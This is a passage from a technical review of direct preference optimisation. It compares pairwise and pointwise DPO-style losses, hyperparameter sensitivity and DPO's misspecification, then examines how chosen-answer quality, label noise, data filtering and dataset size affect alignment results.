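To test whether this matters in practice, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained models with the four pairwise losses and four pointwise ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, which is ORPO's pointwise counterpart). They did not test KTO. Every run in the main comparison started from an SFT model and used a fixed set of pairs. For each loss they tried at least six values of \(\beta\), usually with four learning rates, and compared the best results. SimPO had only one learning rate on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and DPO and IPO had three on the Llama models. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

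The experiments used Llama and Mistral models of 3 to 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on summaries of Reddit posts, and Qwen 2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters trained on worked maths solutions. The table gives three measures: win rate on Arena-Hard, the share of 500 comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary, and average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

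| Loss | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | Maths, Qwen 2.5 7B | Maths, Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.6 | 35.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO (pairwise) | 19.0 | 91.2 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO (pairwise) | 19.1 | 91.4 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO (pairwise) | 21.5 | 91.6 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO (pairwise) | 20.9 | 90.2 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero (pointwise) | 17.3 | 92.6 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
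| NCA (pointwise) | 15.1 | 91.8 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO (pointwise) | 15.2 | 91.4 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT (pointwise) | 13.5 | 87.2 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

After tuning, no loss reliably beats DPO. SimPO scored 2.5 points higher than DPO on Arena-Hard, but their confidence intervals, about two points each way, overlap. In maths, DPO had the highest average at both model sizes, although Gorbatovski and colleagues had tried only six values of \(\beta\) for it and 13 for ORPO. They summarise their results as every method doing about as well as DPO or worse. This summary is slightly unfair to SimPO and ORPO, which had the two highest Arena-Hard scores on the 8-billion-parameter model.

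The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses is clearer. With both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise losses on Arena-Hard and both versions of AlpacaEval 2. If the grouping were irrelevant, a perfect separation in the predicted direction would have a probability of 1 in 70, or 0.014, because there are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the pairwise losses averaged 32.3 and the pointwise losses 30.8. Neither type was consistently better on summaries or on the 3-billion-parameter chat model, and the best loss for summaries was pointwise.

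Even in maths at 14 billion parameters, where the two groups of losses score differently, the gap is only 1.5 points. Every pointwise loss gained nearly seven points over SFT.

The best evidence on what causes the gap comes from two more pairs of losses. The team took the scoring formulas from two other DPO variants, AlphaPO and a version of f-DPO, and put each into both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. At 14 billion parameters, the pairwise version scored 2.4 points higher than the pointwise one with AlphaPO's formula and 0.9 points higher with f-DPO's. At 7 billion, the leads were only 0.2 and 0.3 points.

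These runs also count against the team's claim that the scoring formula is secondary. With the f-DPO formula, the pairwise loss scored 28.4 at 14 billion parameters, 4.4 points below DPO and lower than every pointwise loss in the table. The formula makes little difference among the popular losses, probably because they became popular by working well.

### Settings and stages

Tuning \(\beta\) changed some scores as much as replacing the loss did. ORPO and ASFT originally had no \(\beta\), so Gorbatovski and colleagues added one. On Llama 3.1 8B, tuning it raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. The best \(\beta\) depends on the task. For DPO it was 0.003 for chat on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.1 for maths on Qwen 2.5 7B. For SimPO it ranged from 0.5 for summaries to 20 for maths. A developer who copies a setting from a paper on another task may wrongly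 conclude that the loss is bad.

ORPO's weaker results come mostly from mixing SFT into preference training, not from its odds formula. In a separate experiment that used only UltraFeedback, the original one-stage ORPO scored 14.8 on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. Training the same base model with SFT first, and then with only the preference part of ORPO's loss, raised the score to 24.1, close to DPO's 23.4. Keeping the SFT term in the second stage lowered it to 13.4.

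The reference model seems to help when SFT is very short. With SFT on 1–5% of the usual data, DPO and IPO did better than the other losses. With about 10%, nearly all the methods reached 95% of their full-data score.

### Why pointwise losses might do worse

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call prompt-specific bias. A model's average score for the answers to a prompt may be high for one prompt and low for another, regardless of which answers are better. In the example above, the prompt with scores of 3 and 1 has an average of 2. Pointwise training moves that average towards zero, which leaves a model with limited capacity less room to correct the pairs it still ranks wrongly, whereas the average has no effect on pairwise training.

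If this explanation is right, the difference should appear only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. The model has enough capacity for both jobs when a task is easy, and neither loss achieves much when it is very hard. The team tested the idea on tiny networks with one to eight hidden units, adding an artificial bias to half the prompts, and say the results support it.

The mathematics is sound, because a pairwise loss doesn't change when both scores shift by the same amount. The argument about difficulty is easier to doubt. The team inferred how hard each task was from the model's size and the type of data, so they can explain a missing gap by saying the task was too easy or too hard. Their explanation would be a proper prediction if they fixed a measure of difficulty before training. They also limit the argument to fixed datasets and don't claim that it holds when the policy generates new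 answers during training.

### Twenty variants on school mathematics

Li's comparison, discussed in the previous section, also includes the widest test of DPO variants. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with each of 20 losses, including DPO, using five random seeds per loss and synthetic pairs built from GSM8K's training problems. DPO averaged 49.8% on the GSM8K test. ORPO scored highest at 53.9%, 4.1 points above DPO, and SimPO scored lowest at 38.2%.

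With 19 comparisons against DPO, about one will look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Li therefore divided the threshold by 19 (the Bonferroni correction), which gives 0.0026. ORPO (p = 0.013) and the runner-up, DPOP (p = 0.019), did not meet this stricter threshold. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse. Li concludes that developers "can safely use vanilla DPO".

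The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. DPO's score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. With that much variation and five seeds, ORPO would have needed a lead of roughly six points to be statistically significant. The test would usually miss a real four-point gain, which is more than most developers would want to give up. Li states that five seeds are enough to detect gains of one point with 80% power, which can't be right if a gain of 4.1 points isn't significant.

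The seeds are also in doubt. A bug in the data loader had made runs with different seeds process the data in the same order. Li fixed it and repeated some of the core comparisons, but reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical losses on all five seeds. Their accuracies still varied, so it's unclear what the five scores measure. The training loss was also a poor guide to the result. With SPPO it diverged to 84, yet the model scored 52.6%, higher than with DPO.

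SimPO probably failed more because of its settings than because of the method. Li says each variant used its published defaults, but the table of settings lists the same \(\beta\) of 0.1 for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. SimPO also had a \(\gamma\) of 0.5, so the ratio \(\gamma/\beta\) was 5. For Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues used a ratio of 0.5, which they say SimPO's developers recommend.

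A ratio of 5 is extreme, because the chosen answer's tokens would have to be about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's, on average, before the formula gave the chosen answer better than even odds. Below that point, training gives pairs similar weights. A tied pair has a weight of 0.62, and a pair that the policy already orders correctly, with a large lead of 2 per token, still has a weight of 0.57. With \(\beta\) at 2 and \(\gamma\) at 1, the correctly ordered pair's weight would be 0.05.

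### The reversal at 7 billion parameters

In Li's experiments, the ranking of methods nearly reverses on a larger model. In the core comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, SFT scored 54.4%, IPO 52.2%, KTO 51.2%, DPO 49.1% and SimPO 38.7%. At 7 billion, SimPO led with 85.8%, followed by DPO (83.9%), IPO (81.4%), KTO (80.2%) and SFT (76.4%). Li recommends SimPO for models of this size.

The larger models were trained with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. To check whether this explained the reversal, Li ran both kinds of training at 3 billion parameters and found almost no difference.

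The marking method matters much more. In the scores above, answers counted only if they were in GSM8K's standard layout. When Li accepted answers in any layout, the 7-billion-parameter DPO model scored 85.0%, IPO 83.1%, KTO 82.5%, SimPO 81.0% and SFT 80.3%. SimPO is then worst of the four preference losses, as it was on the small model. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal, but still presents it as an effect of scale. SFT does fall from first place to last under either marking method, so marking does not explain that part of the reversal.

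Gorbatovski and colleagues found a similar result with their tuned models. On Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K accuracy was 83.0% with DPO and 78.9% with SimPO. They started from the base model and Li from the instruction-tuned one, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to prefer SimPO for mathematics at this model size.

### More algorithms on a 2-billion-parameter model

Spangher and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for all of their roughly 3,500 runs. They tested every algorithm on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with the same search budget of three values for each of three settings. They then used a 7-billion-parameter Gemma judge to compare the best version of each algorithm with the SFT model on 200 prompts.

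DPO won 69% of comparisons on both tasks. IPO matched it on summaries but won only 51% on the other task, and KTO won 57% and 59%. The study did not include SimPO or ORPO.

The 18-point gap between DPO and IPO seems to contradict the near-tie in the larger study. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because with 200 prompts each win rate has a margin of error of about seven points. The judge was only about 70% accurate, but random errors would shrink real differences by pulling win rates towards 50%. A consistent bias in the judge could still favour one method.

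The hyperparameter search may explain some of this result. The team tried 0, 0.5 and 1 for IPO's regularisation weight, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found their best values of IPO's \(\beta\) between 0.001 and 0.05. The two parameters may not be defined in the same way, but a search of three values could easily have missed a good setting.

The DPO in this study is also an online version, which collects new preferences during training. Its good results are therefore weak evidence of how well DPO works on a fixed dataset, which is what the other two studies tested.

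### Problems that a better loss could fix

All three comparisons test which loss is better on average on ordinary data, but some variants have a narrower purpose. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several that deal with disagreement between annotators. MinMax-DPO, for example, maximises the policy's worst result across groups of annotators, so that the majority's taste doesn't decide everything. This can't be tested on UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 supplied all the scores, or on Li's synthetic maths pairs. Other losses use information that a plain pair lacks. Nvidia's reward-aware loss, for example, takes into account how much better one answer is than the other.

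DPO also faces a theoretical objection, set out in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025). Rafailov and colleagues built the method on an exact solution that assumes the policy can assign any probability to any answer. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so raising the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

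DPO in effect searches for the policy whose implied rewards best match the annotators' choices. If no available policy matches them exactly, DPO returns the closest one, and Gopalan and colleagues prove that which policy is closest depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. Statisticians call such a method misspecified, meaning that the true answer lies outside the set it searches, so more data doesn't help.

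In one example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter \(\theta\), and it gives the answers probabilities proportional to \(e^{\theta}\), \(e^{-\theta}\) and 1. At the start, \(\theta=0\), so each answer is equally likely and the average reward is 2. With only one parameter, the policy can't make the first answer more likely without making the second, which is the best, less likely.

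Suppose nearly all the labelled pairs compare the first answer with the third. Annotators mostly prefer the first, which is better. DPO increases \(\theta\) to match their choices. With \(\beta\) at 10, \(\theta\) ends up at about 0.1, the probability of the best answer falls from 33% to 30%, and the average reward drops to 1.97. The policy gets worse even with fair labels, an unlimited supply of them and perfect optimisation.

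With an accurate reward model, the two-stage method behind PPO would do better here. It would give the second answer the highest reward and move \(\theta\) to about -0.05, for an average reward of 2.02. This is a theoretical reason to expect some advantage for PPO even when both methods use the same pairs.

How often this happens in language models is unknown. The example uses a policy with one parameter, and a model with billions is much more flexible. The example and the guarantee for the proposed repair also assume a large \(\beta\), which keeps the policy very close to the reference model. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, the best \(\beta\) values for DPO were between 0.003 and 0.1, so developers usually let the policy move much further.

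AuxDPO fixes this by adding an adjustable number to the implied reward of every answer in the dataset. These numbers account for the part of the annotators' preferences that the policy can't represent, so training no longer distorts the policy's probabilities to fit that part. A penalty restricts the numbers to adjustments that would leave the two-stage method's solution unchanged. Without the penalty, the numbers alone could fit all the preferences, and the policy would learn nothing.

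Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The original model scored 25.4%, DPO 27.1%, IPO 31.7% and AuxDPO 39.3%. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, the gap was smaller, with DPO at 46.6% and AuxDPO at 52.0%. AuxDPO's gain from UltraFeedback is surprisingly large, since Ivison and colleagues found that preference pairs of this kind changed scores on the older MMLU by less than a point. AuxDPO may have taught the model to give answers in a format the marking accepts, which would raise the score without adding knowledge. None of the three broader comparisons included AuxDPO, so there is no independent check on its lead.

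In the three-answer example, a developer can also avoid the failure without changing the loss. If most of the pairs compare the first answer with the second, ordinary DPO moves \(\theta\) to about -0.05, the same value that the two-stage method reaches.

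## What makes a preference pair useful

One GSM8K problem asks how many clips a girl sold in April and May, and the right answer is 72. A useful pair might match a clear, chosen answer that reaches 72 with a rejected one that reaches 24 because it counts only May's sales. The pair would be worse if the chosen answer had a muddled explanation or the rejected answer was nearly as good, and worse still if a hurried annotator had chosen the answer of 24. A model that already solves every problem of this kind would learn little even from a good pair.

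A pair's value depends on the quality of the chosen answer, the gap between the two answers, the accuracy of the label and how difficult the pair is for the model being trained. Comparisons of whole datasets can't separate the effects of these properties, because they all change at once. Two 2025 studies varied the first two properties and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Both started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute built from Llama 3.1 8B, and trained it with DPO.

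### Better chosen answers

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them from best to worst with a reward model, and made pairs from different ranks. The AlpacaEval 2 scores in the table are length-corrected, and the average also covers GSM8K, MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | Average of five tests |
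|---|---|---|---|---|
| (SFT model) | | 12.7 | 76.8 | 54.5 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 59.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 60.2 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 62.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 64.3 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 | 62.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 | 62.8 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 | 62.0 |

Improving the chosen answers from low quality to the best available, while always rejecting the worst answer, added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Lowering the rejected answers from high quality to the worst available, while always choosing the best answer, added only 2.9. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answer is the dominant factor. The gap was smaller on the average of the five tests, where the two changes added 4.4 and 2.3 points.

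The first of these changes also widened the gap between the answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the chosen answer's quality. To separate the two, Pan and colleagues built further sets of pairs. With the gap held roughly constant, better chosen answers added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gap was large and 7.1 when it was small. With identical chosen answers, widening the gap added only 1.4 points in one comparison, and only 0.8 in another even though the gap more than tripled.

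SFT on the best answers alone scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, almost as high as DPO on the best-worst pairs. So when the chosen answers are much better than the model's own, SFT on them can provide most of the benefit on this test. But DPO scored three to five points higher on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA.

### Learning from weak answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) report results that imitation can't explain. They argue that a model can learn from the difference between two answers (the delta) even if neither is better than what it already writes.

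Their simplest experiment measured how many bold section headings a model uses. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it averaged 81.1 and turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO on pairs in which both answers had three headings left the average almost unchanged, and preferring two headings to three reduced it to 1.1. The experiment shows that DPO can push a model far beyond anything in its training answers.

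For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues took the prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data and replaced all the answers. A small model wrote every chosen answer, and an even smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected one. They counted the larger model's answer as the better one without having a judge compare the two.

| Chosen / rejected answers from | Chosen model's GSM8K score | GSM8K after DPO | Chosen model's average | Average after DPO |
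|---|---|---|---|---|
| (SFT model) | | 76.0 | | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B / 1B | 75.7 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B / 0.5B | 66.2 | 79.8 | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B / 1.5B | 77.7 | 83.4 | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | | 84.2 | | 63.0 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. The best of the cheap datasets matched the original, which the Tülu 3 team had built with answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels. In a talk about this work, Geng and Lambert (2026, *Research in the Wild*) also report the results of SFT on each side of the Llama pairs. Training on the 3B model's answers lowered the GSM8K score from 76.0 to 70.3, and training on the 1B model's answers lowered it to 46.4.

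The most commonly quoted result, on GSM8K with Llama answers, is not the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because the 3B model was only 0.3 points weaker on that test than the model in training. The 3B model was also "weak" only on average across benchmarks. It was clearly stronger than the starting model on MATH (a harder set of mathematics problems), AlpacaEval 2, IFEval and TruthfulQA, which together account for about four-fifths of the total gain.

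The pairs from Qwen's 1.5B and 0.5B models are a stricter test. The 1.5B model was weaker than the starting model on nine of the 11 benchmarks, often by a wide margin, yet DPO on these pairs raised the starting model's scores on eight of those nine. On IFEval, for instance, the two Qwen models scored 44.2 and 28.8, while the starting model rose from 71.3 to 72.5. Most of these gains are small, but they are hard to explain as copying.

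Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. Performance after DPO rose with the average score gap between the two answers in a pair until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the starting model's own, but made little difference after that. This fits Ivison and colleagues' finding that, on Tülu 2, pairs from strong models worked no better than pairs from middling ones.

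Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Training lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when the rejected answers are much better than the model's own, because DPO then trains the model away from good behaviour.

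### Whether both findings can be right

Pan and colleagues' own mathematics leaves room for delta learning. They show that if the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, \(\pi_w\) and \(\pi_l\), the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

\[
\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)
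\]

Suppose an answer is either right or wrong, and the starting model, which is also the reference model, is right 60% of the time. The chosen answers come from a weaker model that is right 40% of the time, and the rejected ones from a model that is right 20% of the time. Right answers are then twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected, and wrong answers three-quarters as common. With \(\beta\) at 1, multiplying the reference model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for right answers and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 for wrong ones. The trained policy is therefore right 1.2 / 1.5 = 80% of the time, although only 40% of the chosen answers were right.

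If the rejected answers come from the starting model instead, the same formula gives a policy that is right 40% of the time, as often as the chosen answers are. Pan and colleagues cite this special case when they argue that the chosen answers limit how good the policy can become. That limit depends on where the rejected answers come from, so it isn't a general property of DPO.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model that sorts inputs into two classes. On average, training on pairs moves the model's weights in the direction

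\[
\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}
\]

where \(\theta_c\) and \(\theta_r\) are the weights of the models that supplied the chosen and rejected labels. The first is closer to the truth than the second, so the difference between them points partly towards the truth, even if neither is accurate. In one case, the model in training is right 80% of the time and the other two are right 70% and 60% of the time. With more than 2,000 weights, at least 90% of such pairs of models would improve it. The proof relies on the errors of the three models being mostly unrelated. Language models train on much of the same web text and probably share many errors, so the guarantee may not carry over.

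The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. In Pan and colleagues' results, training on pairs of a low-quality answer and the worst answer still raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 25.8, over half the gain from the best pairs. Both studies also found that widening an already large quality gap between the two answers adds little.

The two studies still disagree about how long better chosen answers keep helping. Pan and colleagues saw gains all the way to the top rank, while Geng and colleagues saw them level off once the chosen answers were as good as the model's own. The studies use "quality" to mean different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to choose the best answer to each prompt, and its scores may favour the same kinds of answers as AlpacaEval's judge. Geng and colleagues changed which model wrote all the chosen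 answers. Many of Pan and colleagues' lower-ranked answers may also have been worse than the starting model's own, in which case a gain from replacing them would be consistent with both studies.

The evidence suggests that strong chosen answers are worth using when they are available, and that two small models can supply useful pairs when they aren't. The Allen Institute applied this approach to its Olmo 3 model. According to Geng and Lambert, the Olmo 3 team had trouble getting DPO to work until it deliberately included answers from weak models, rejected the worst answer to each prompt, and used pairs built on the delta-learning rule. They say that SmolLM3, another open model, ended up with a similar setup.

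### Wrong labels and honest disagreement

Researchers have measured the reliability of preference labels by comparing several kinds of annotator:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two InstructGPT contractors | about 73% |
| GPT-4 and human annotators | about 65% |
| "The larger model's answer is better" and GPT-4o | 80.5% |
| Labels in four public datasets and a reward model | 70–80% |

Geng and colleagues take the second figure, an estimate, from the AlpacaFarm study and the third from their own pairs. The last comes from Djuhera and colleagues, who checked the labels in TuluDPO (the Tülu 3 preference data), UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and a mixture called ORPO, which shares its name with the loss function.

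None of these figures is an error rate, because two people can disagree about the blunt and the warm answer to a panicking presenter without either being wrong, and a reward model also makes mistakes. If the contractors were all equally reliable and every pair equally hard, their 73% agreement would mean that each label matched the majority view about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. In practice, disagreement is probably concentrated on pairs that are nearly tied, where a wrong label does less harm. Djuhera and colleagues found many such pairs in HelpSteer. Labels in a fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, matched the reward model more often, perhaps because a bug is easier to recognise than a slightly worse explanation.

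Random labelling mistakes weaken the signal but don't reverse it. Suppose annotators prefer the better of two answers 90% of the time, and mistakes then flip a fifth of the labels. The better answer still wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two rewards shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0.

DPO is more sensitive to wrong labels than this suggests, because it gives the most weight to pairs where the policy's ordering disagrees with the label. Suppose the policy already favours the better answer by a margin of 2. The pair gets a weight of 0.12 if it is labelled correctly and 0.88 if it is mislabelled. If one in ten such pairs is mislabelled, those pairs account for 45% of the total weight.

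Even so, Geng and colleagues found that relabelling made little difference on average. They took their best dataset, in which the 3B Qwen model's answer always counted as better, and had GPT-4o choose the better answer instead. GPT-4o disagreed with the original labels on about a fifth of the pairs, yet the average score after DPO was 63.4 with the original labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's. Scores on individual tests changed more, with TruthfulQA rising from 57.7 to 62.4 and MATH falling from 42.6 to 40.6.

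Errors in the same direction are more dangerous, because extra data doesn't average them out. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval's prompts, which Geng and colleagues attribute to the usual bias of AI judges towards length. Labels based on model size have a different weakness. The 3B Qwen model is easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safety training) than the 1.5B one, so its answers are a poor guide to resisting jailbreaks. After DPO on these pairs, the trained model's average score for jailbreak resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The larger Qwen model's weakness can't be the whole explanation, because the score also fell to 82.0 with the Llama pairs, where the larger model is the more resistant one. It fell to 79.1 with the original Tülu 3 data, so the shared prompts may be part of the cause.

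### Filtering public datasets

Djuhera and colleagues tried to turn checks like these into a better dataset. They used two models to annotate every pair in the five public datasets. Llama 3.3 70B labelled each prompt's task type, difficulty and writing quality, and a smaller reward model scored both answers. Llama rated at least three-quarters of the prompts good or excellent in every dataset except HelpSteer, where it rated 35% average or worse. Chosen answers also tended to receive higher rewards when the prompts were better.

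Their first filter kept a pair only if it met all of these conditions:

- The prompt was good or excellent, and harder than "very easy".
- The reward model preferred the chosen answer to the rejected one.
- The chosen answer's reward was above the bottom quarter of its dataset, or in the top fifth for Code-Preference-Pairs, to keep code from taking over the mixture.

After duplicates were removed, the filtered dataset had about 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.2 over 14 benchmarks when trained on the filtered data, only slightly above the 54.0 it averaged with TuluDPO, and it scored lower on coding and instruction following. On two of the eight models tested, the filtered data did worse than TuluDPO overall.

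The team decided that the filter had removed too many useful examples of particular tasks. They added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, requiring only that the reward model agree with the label. They then added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with average prompts but high rewards. The final mixture, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs and is still 30% smaller than TuluDPO. Besides its lead on Llama and Qwen, it beat TuluDPO on the other six models by 1.1 to 1.9 points.

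Those last 3,000 pairs make up less than 2% of the mixture but improved the average on every model, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Filtering every prompt to the same high standard had evidently removed some useful pairs. But the team chose the additions after seeing where the first version fell short, then tested the new version on the same benchmarks, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tests. The main comparison also has no unfiltered mixture of the five datasets, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from removing bad pairs and how much from combining sources.

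### Pairs that suit one model and not another

A filter like this keeps or removes the same pairs for every model. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a pair can help one model and harm another, so developers should select pairs for the model they are training.

They measured a pair's value by its influence, which estimates whether an update on that pair \(d\) would also reduce the loss on a separate validation set:

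\[
\mathrm{influence}(d)=\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell(d)
\]

Each gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest. If the gradients of the pair's loss and the validation loss point the same way, a step that lowers the loss on the pair also lowers the validation loss. Their values depend on the model's current parameters \(\theta\), so the same pair can influence different models differently.

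Zhang and colleagues split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued DPO on each group, using two small models. The pairs with the lowest influence made the models worse at ranking unseen pairs. More surprisingly, the pairs with the highest influence caused overfitting, with very wide margins on a few pairs and narrower margins on many others. The middle group worked best. This is plausible because validation labels contain the same disagreements as training labels, but the test set had only 300 pairs.

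Computing influence is slow, so for larger experiments the team used two faster scores. One is the policy's DPO margin on the pair. The other is the difference in loss on the pair between the policy and a copy trained on validation data. They kept pairs in the middle range of both scores, which left 52% to 64% of the data. The table gives win rates against each SFT model on UltraFeedback's test prompts. The reward-model filter kept the same number of pairs.

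| Pairs used for DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.6 | 61.4 | 70.5 | 65.9 | 75.3 |
| Reward-model filter | 82.7 | 64.2 | 75.7 | 70.8 | 81.5 |
| Selected for the model | 84.0 | 67.3 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 86.1 |

Choosing pairs to suit the model being trained beat the general filter on all five models, by 1.3 to 7.7 points. Training only on the pairs this method dropped gave much worse results, with win rates of 64.3% on Llama and 54.8% on Qwen.

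But the general filter also helped every model, by 2.8 to 6.2 points, so much of a pair's value must be common to all of them. The remaining gain may not come entirely from matching pairs to models, because the model-specific method used validation pairs that the reward-model filter didn't. Training one model on the pairs selected for another would be a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues do report that the selections overlapped more within the Pythia family than between families, as expected from their argument.

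They also point out that filtering by GPT-4's scores can do harm. On Vicuna-Bench, it raised Llama's win rate from 73.8% to 80.3% but lowered Qwen's from 62.1% to 52.2%. Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions, so Qwen's ten-point drop could be partly chance. On AlpacaEval, the same filter barely changed Qwen's win rate.

If a pair's value depends on the model, developers have to select pairs again for each model. The faster scores make this practical. For 5,000 pairs and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, they took about five minutes to compute on one processor, compared with ten hours for the full influence calculation.

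## How results change with the number of pairs

A preference dataset can grow in three ways. Suppose a team has 1,000 prompts, each with one labelled pair of answers, and can pay for 5,000 more labels. It could collect 5,000 new prompts and label one pair for each. It could sample two more answers to each existing prompt, making four answers and therefore six pairs, and label the five new pairs. Or it could ask five more people to judge each existing pair.

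More labels per pair make the final label more reliable. Judging by how often InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other, a single label matches the majority view about 84% of the time. If annotators make mistakes independently, the majority of three labels matches it 93% of the time, and the majority of five 97%. The gain is smaller if annotators share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, because they then make the same mistakes.

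The effect of extra pairs also depends on whether they train a reward model, as in PPO, or the policy itself, as in DPO.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Human labels cost too much for an experiment with millions of pairs, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For each question, they drew two answers with different net votes and marked the higher-voted one as chosen. They picked StackExchange after training reward models on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The StackExchange model scored 84.4 on RewardBench, compared with 77.0 for the Reddit model and 69.0 for the Quora model.

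They then trained Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs and followed the loss on 12 test sets. Whether more data helped depended on the kind of test and the size of the model:

| What the test asks of the reward model | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a planted error or an off-topic answer (3 sets) | improved | improved | improved |
| Prefer the correct answer in coding, maths, knowledge and instruction following (6 sets) | no improvement | slight improvement on two sets, worse on the harder ones | improved |
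| Agree with the tastes of people or GPT-4 (3 sets) | no improvement | no improvement | no improvement |

Where the loss improved, it roughly followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage. If each doubling cut the loss by 5%, for example, going from 100,000 pairs to 15 million would cut it by 31%. The last doubling would require 7.5 million new pairs to achieve the same 5% cut that the first achieved with 100,000.

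Wang and colleagues think style explains part of the failure on matters of taste. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of validation pairs when the chosen answer was longer, but on only 57% when it was shorter. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second slowly rose, which means that much of the extra data served to correct a crude preference for length. Chatbot Arena's voters and GPT-4 share some of that preference, so a reward model that loses it will agree with them less often.

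Style can't be the whole explanation, because more data also failed to help on the third test of taste, where adjusting for style hardly changed the results. That test used labels from trained annotators (a dataset called HelpSteer2). Wang and colleagues don't settle on an explanation.

The choice of test also affects how much data seems to be enough. The team had the 72-billion-parameter reward model pick the best of 256 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval score peaked after 600,000 training pairs, but the Arena-Hard score kept rising until about 10 million. The team suggests this is because Arena-Hard's judge has instructions to value concise answers and AlpacaEval's doesn't.

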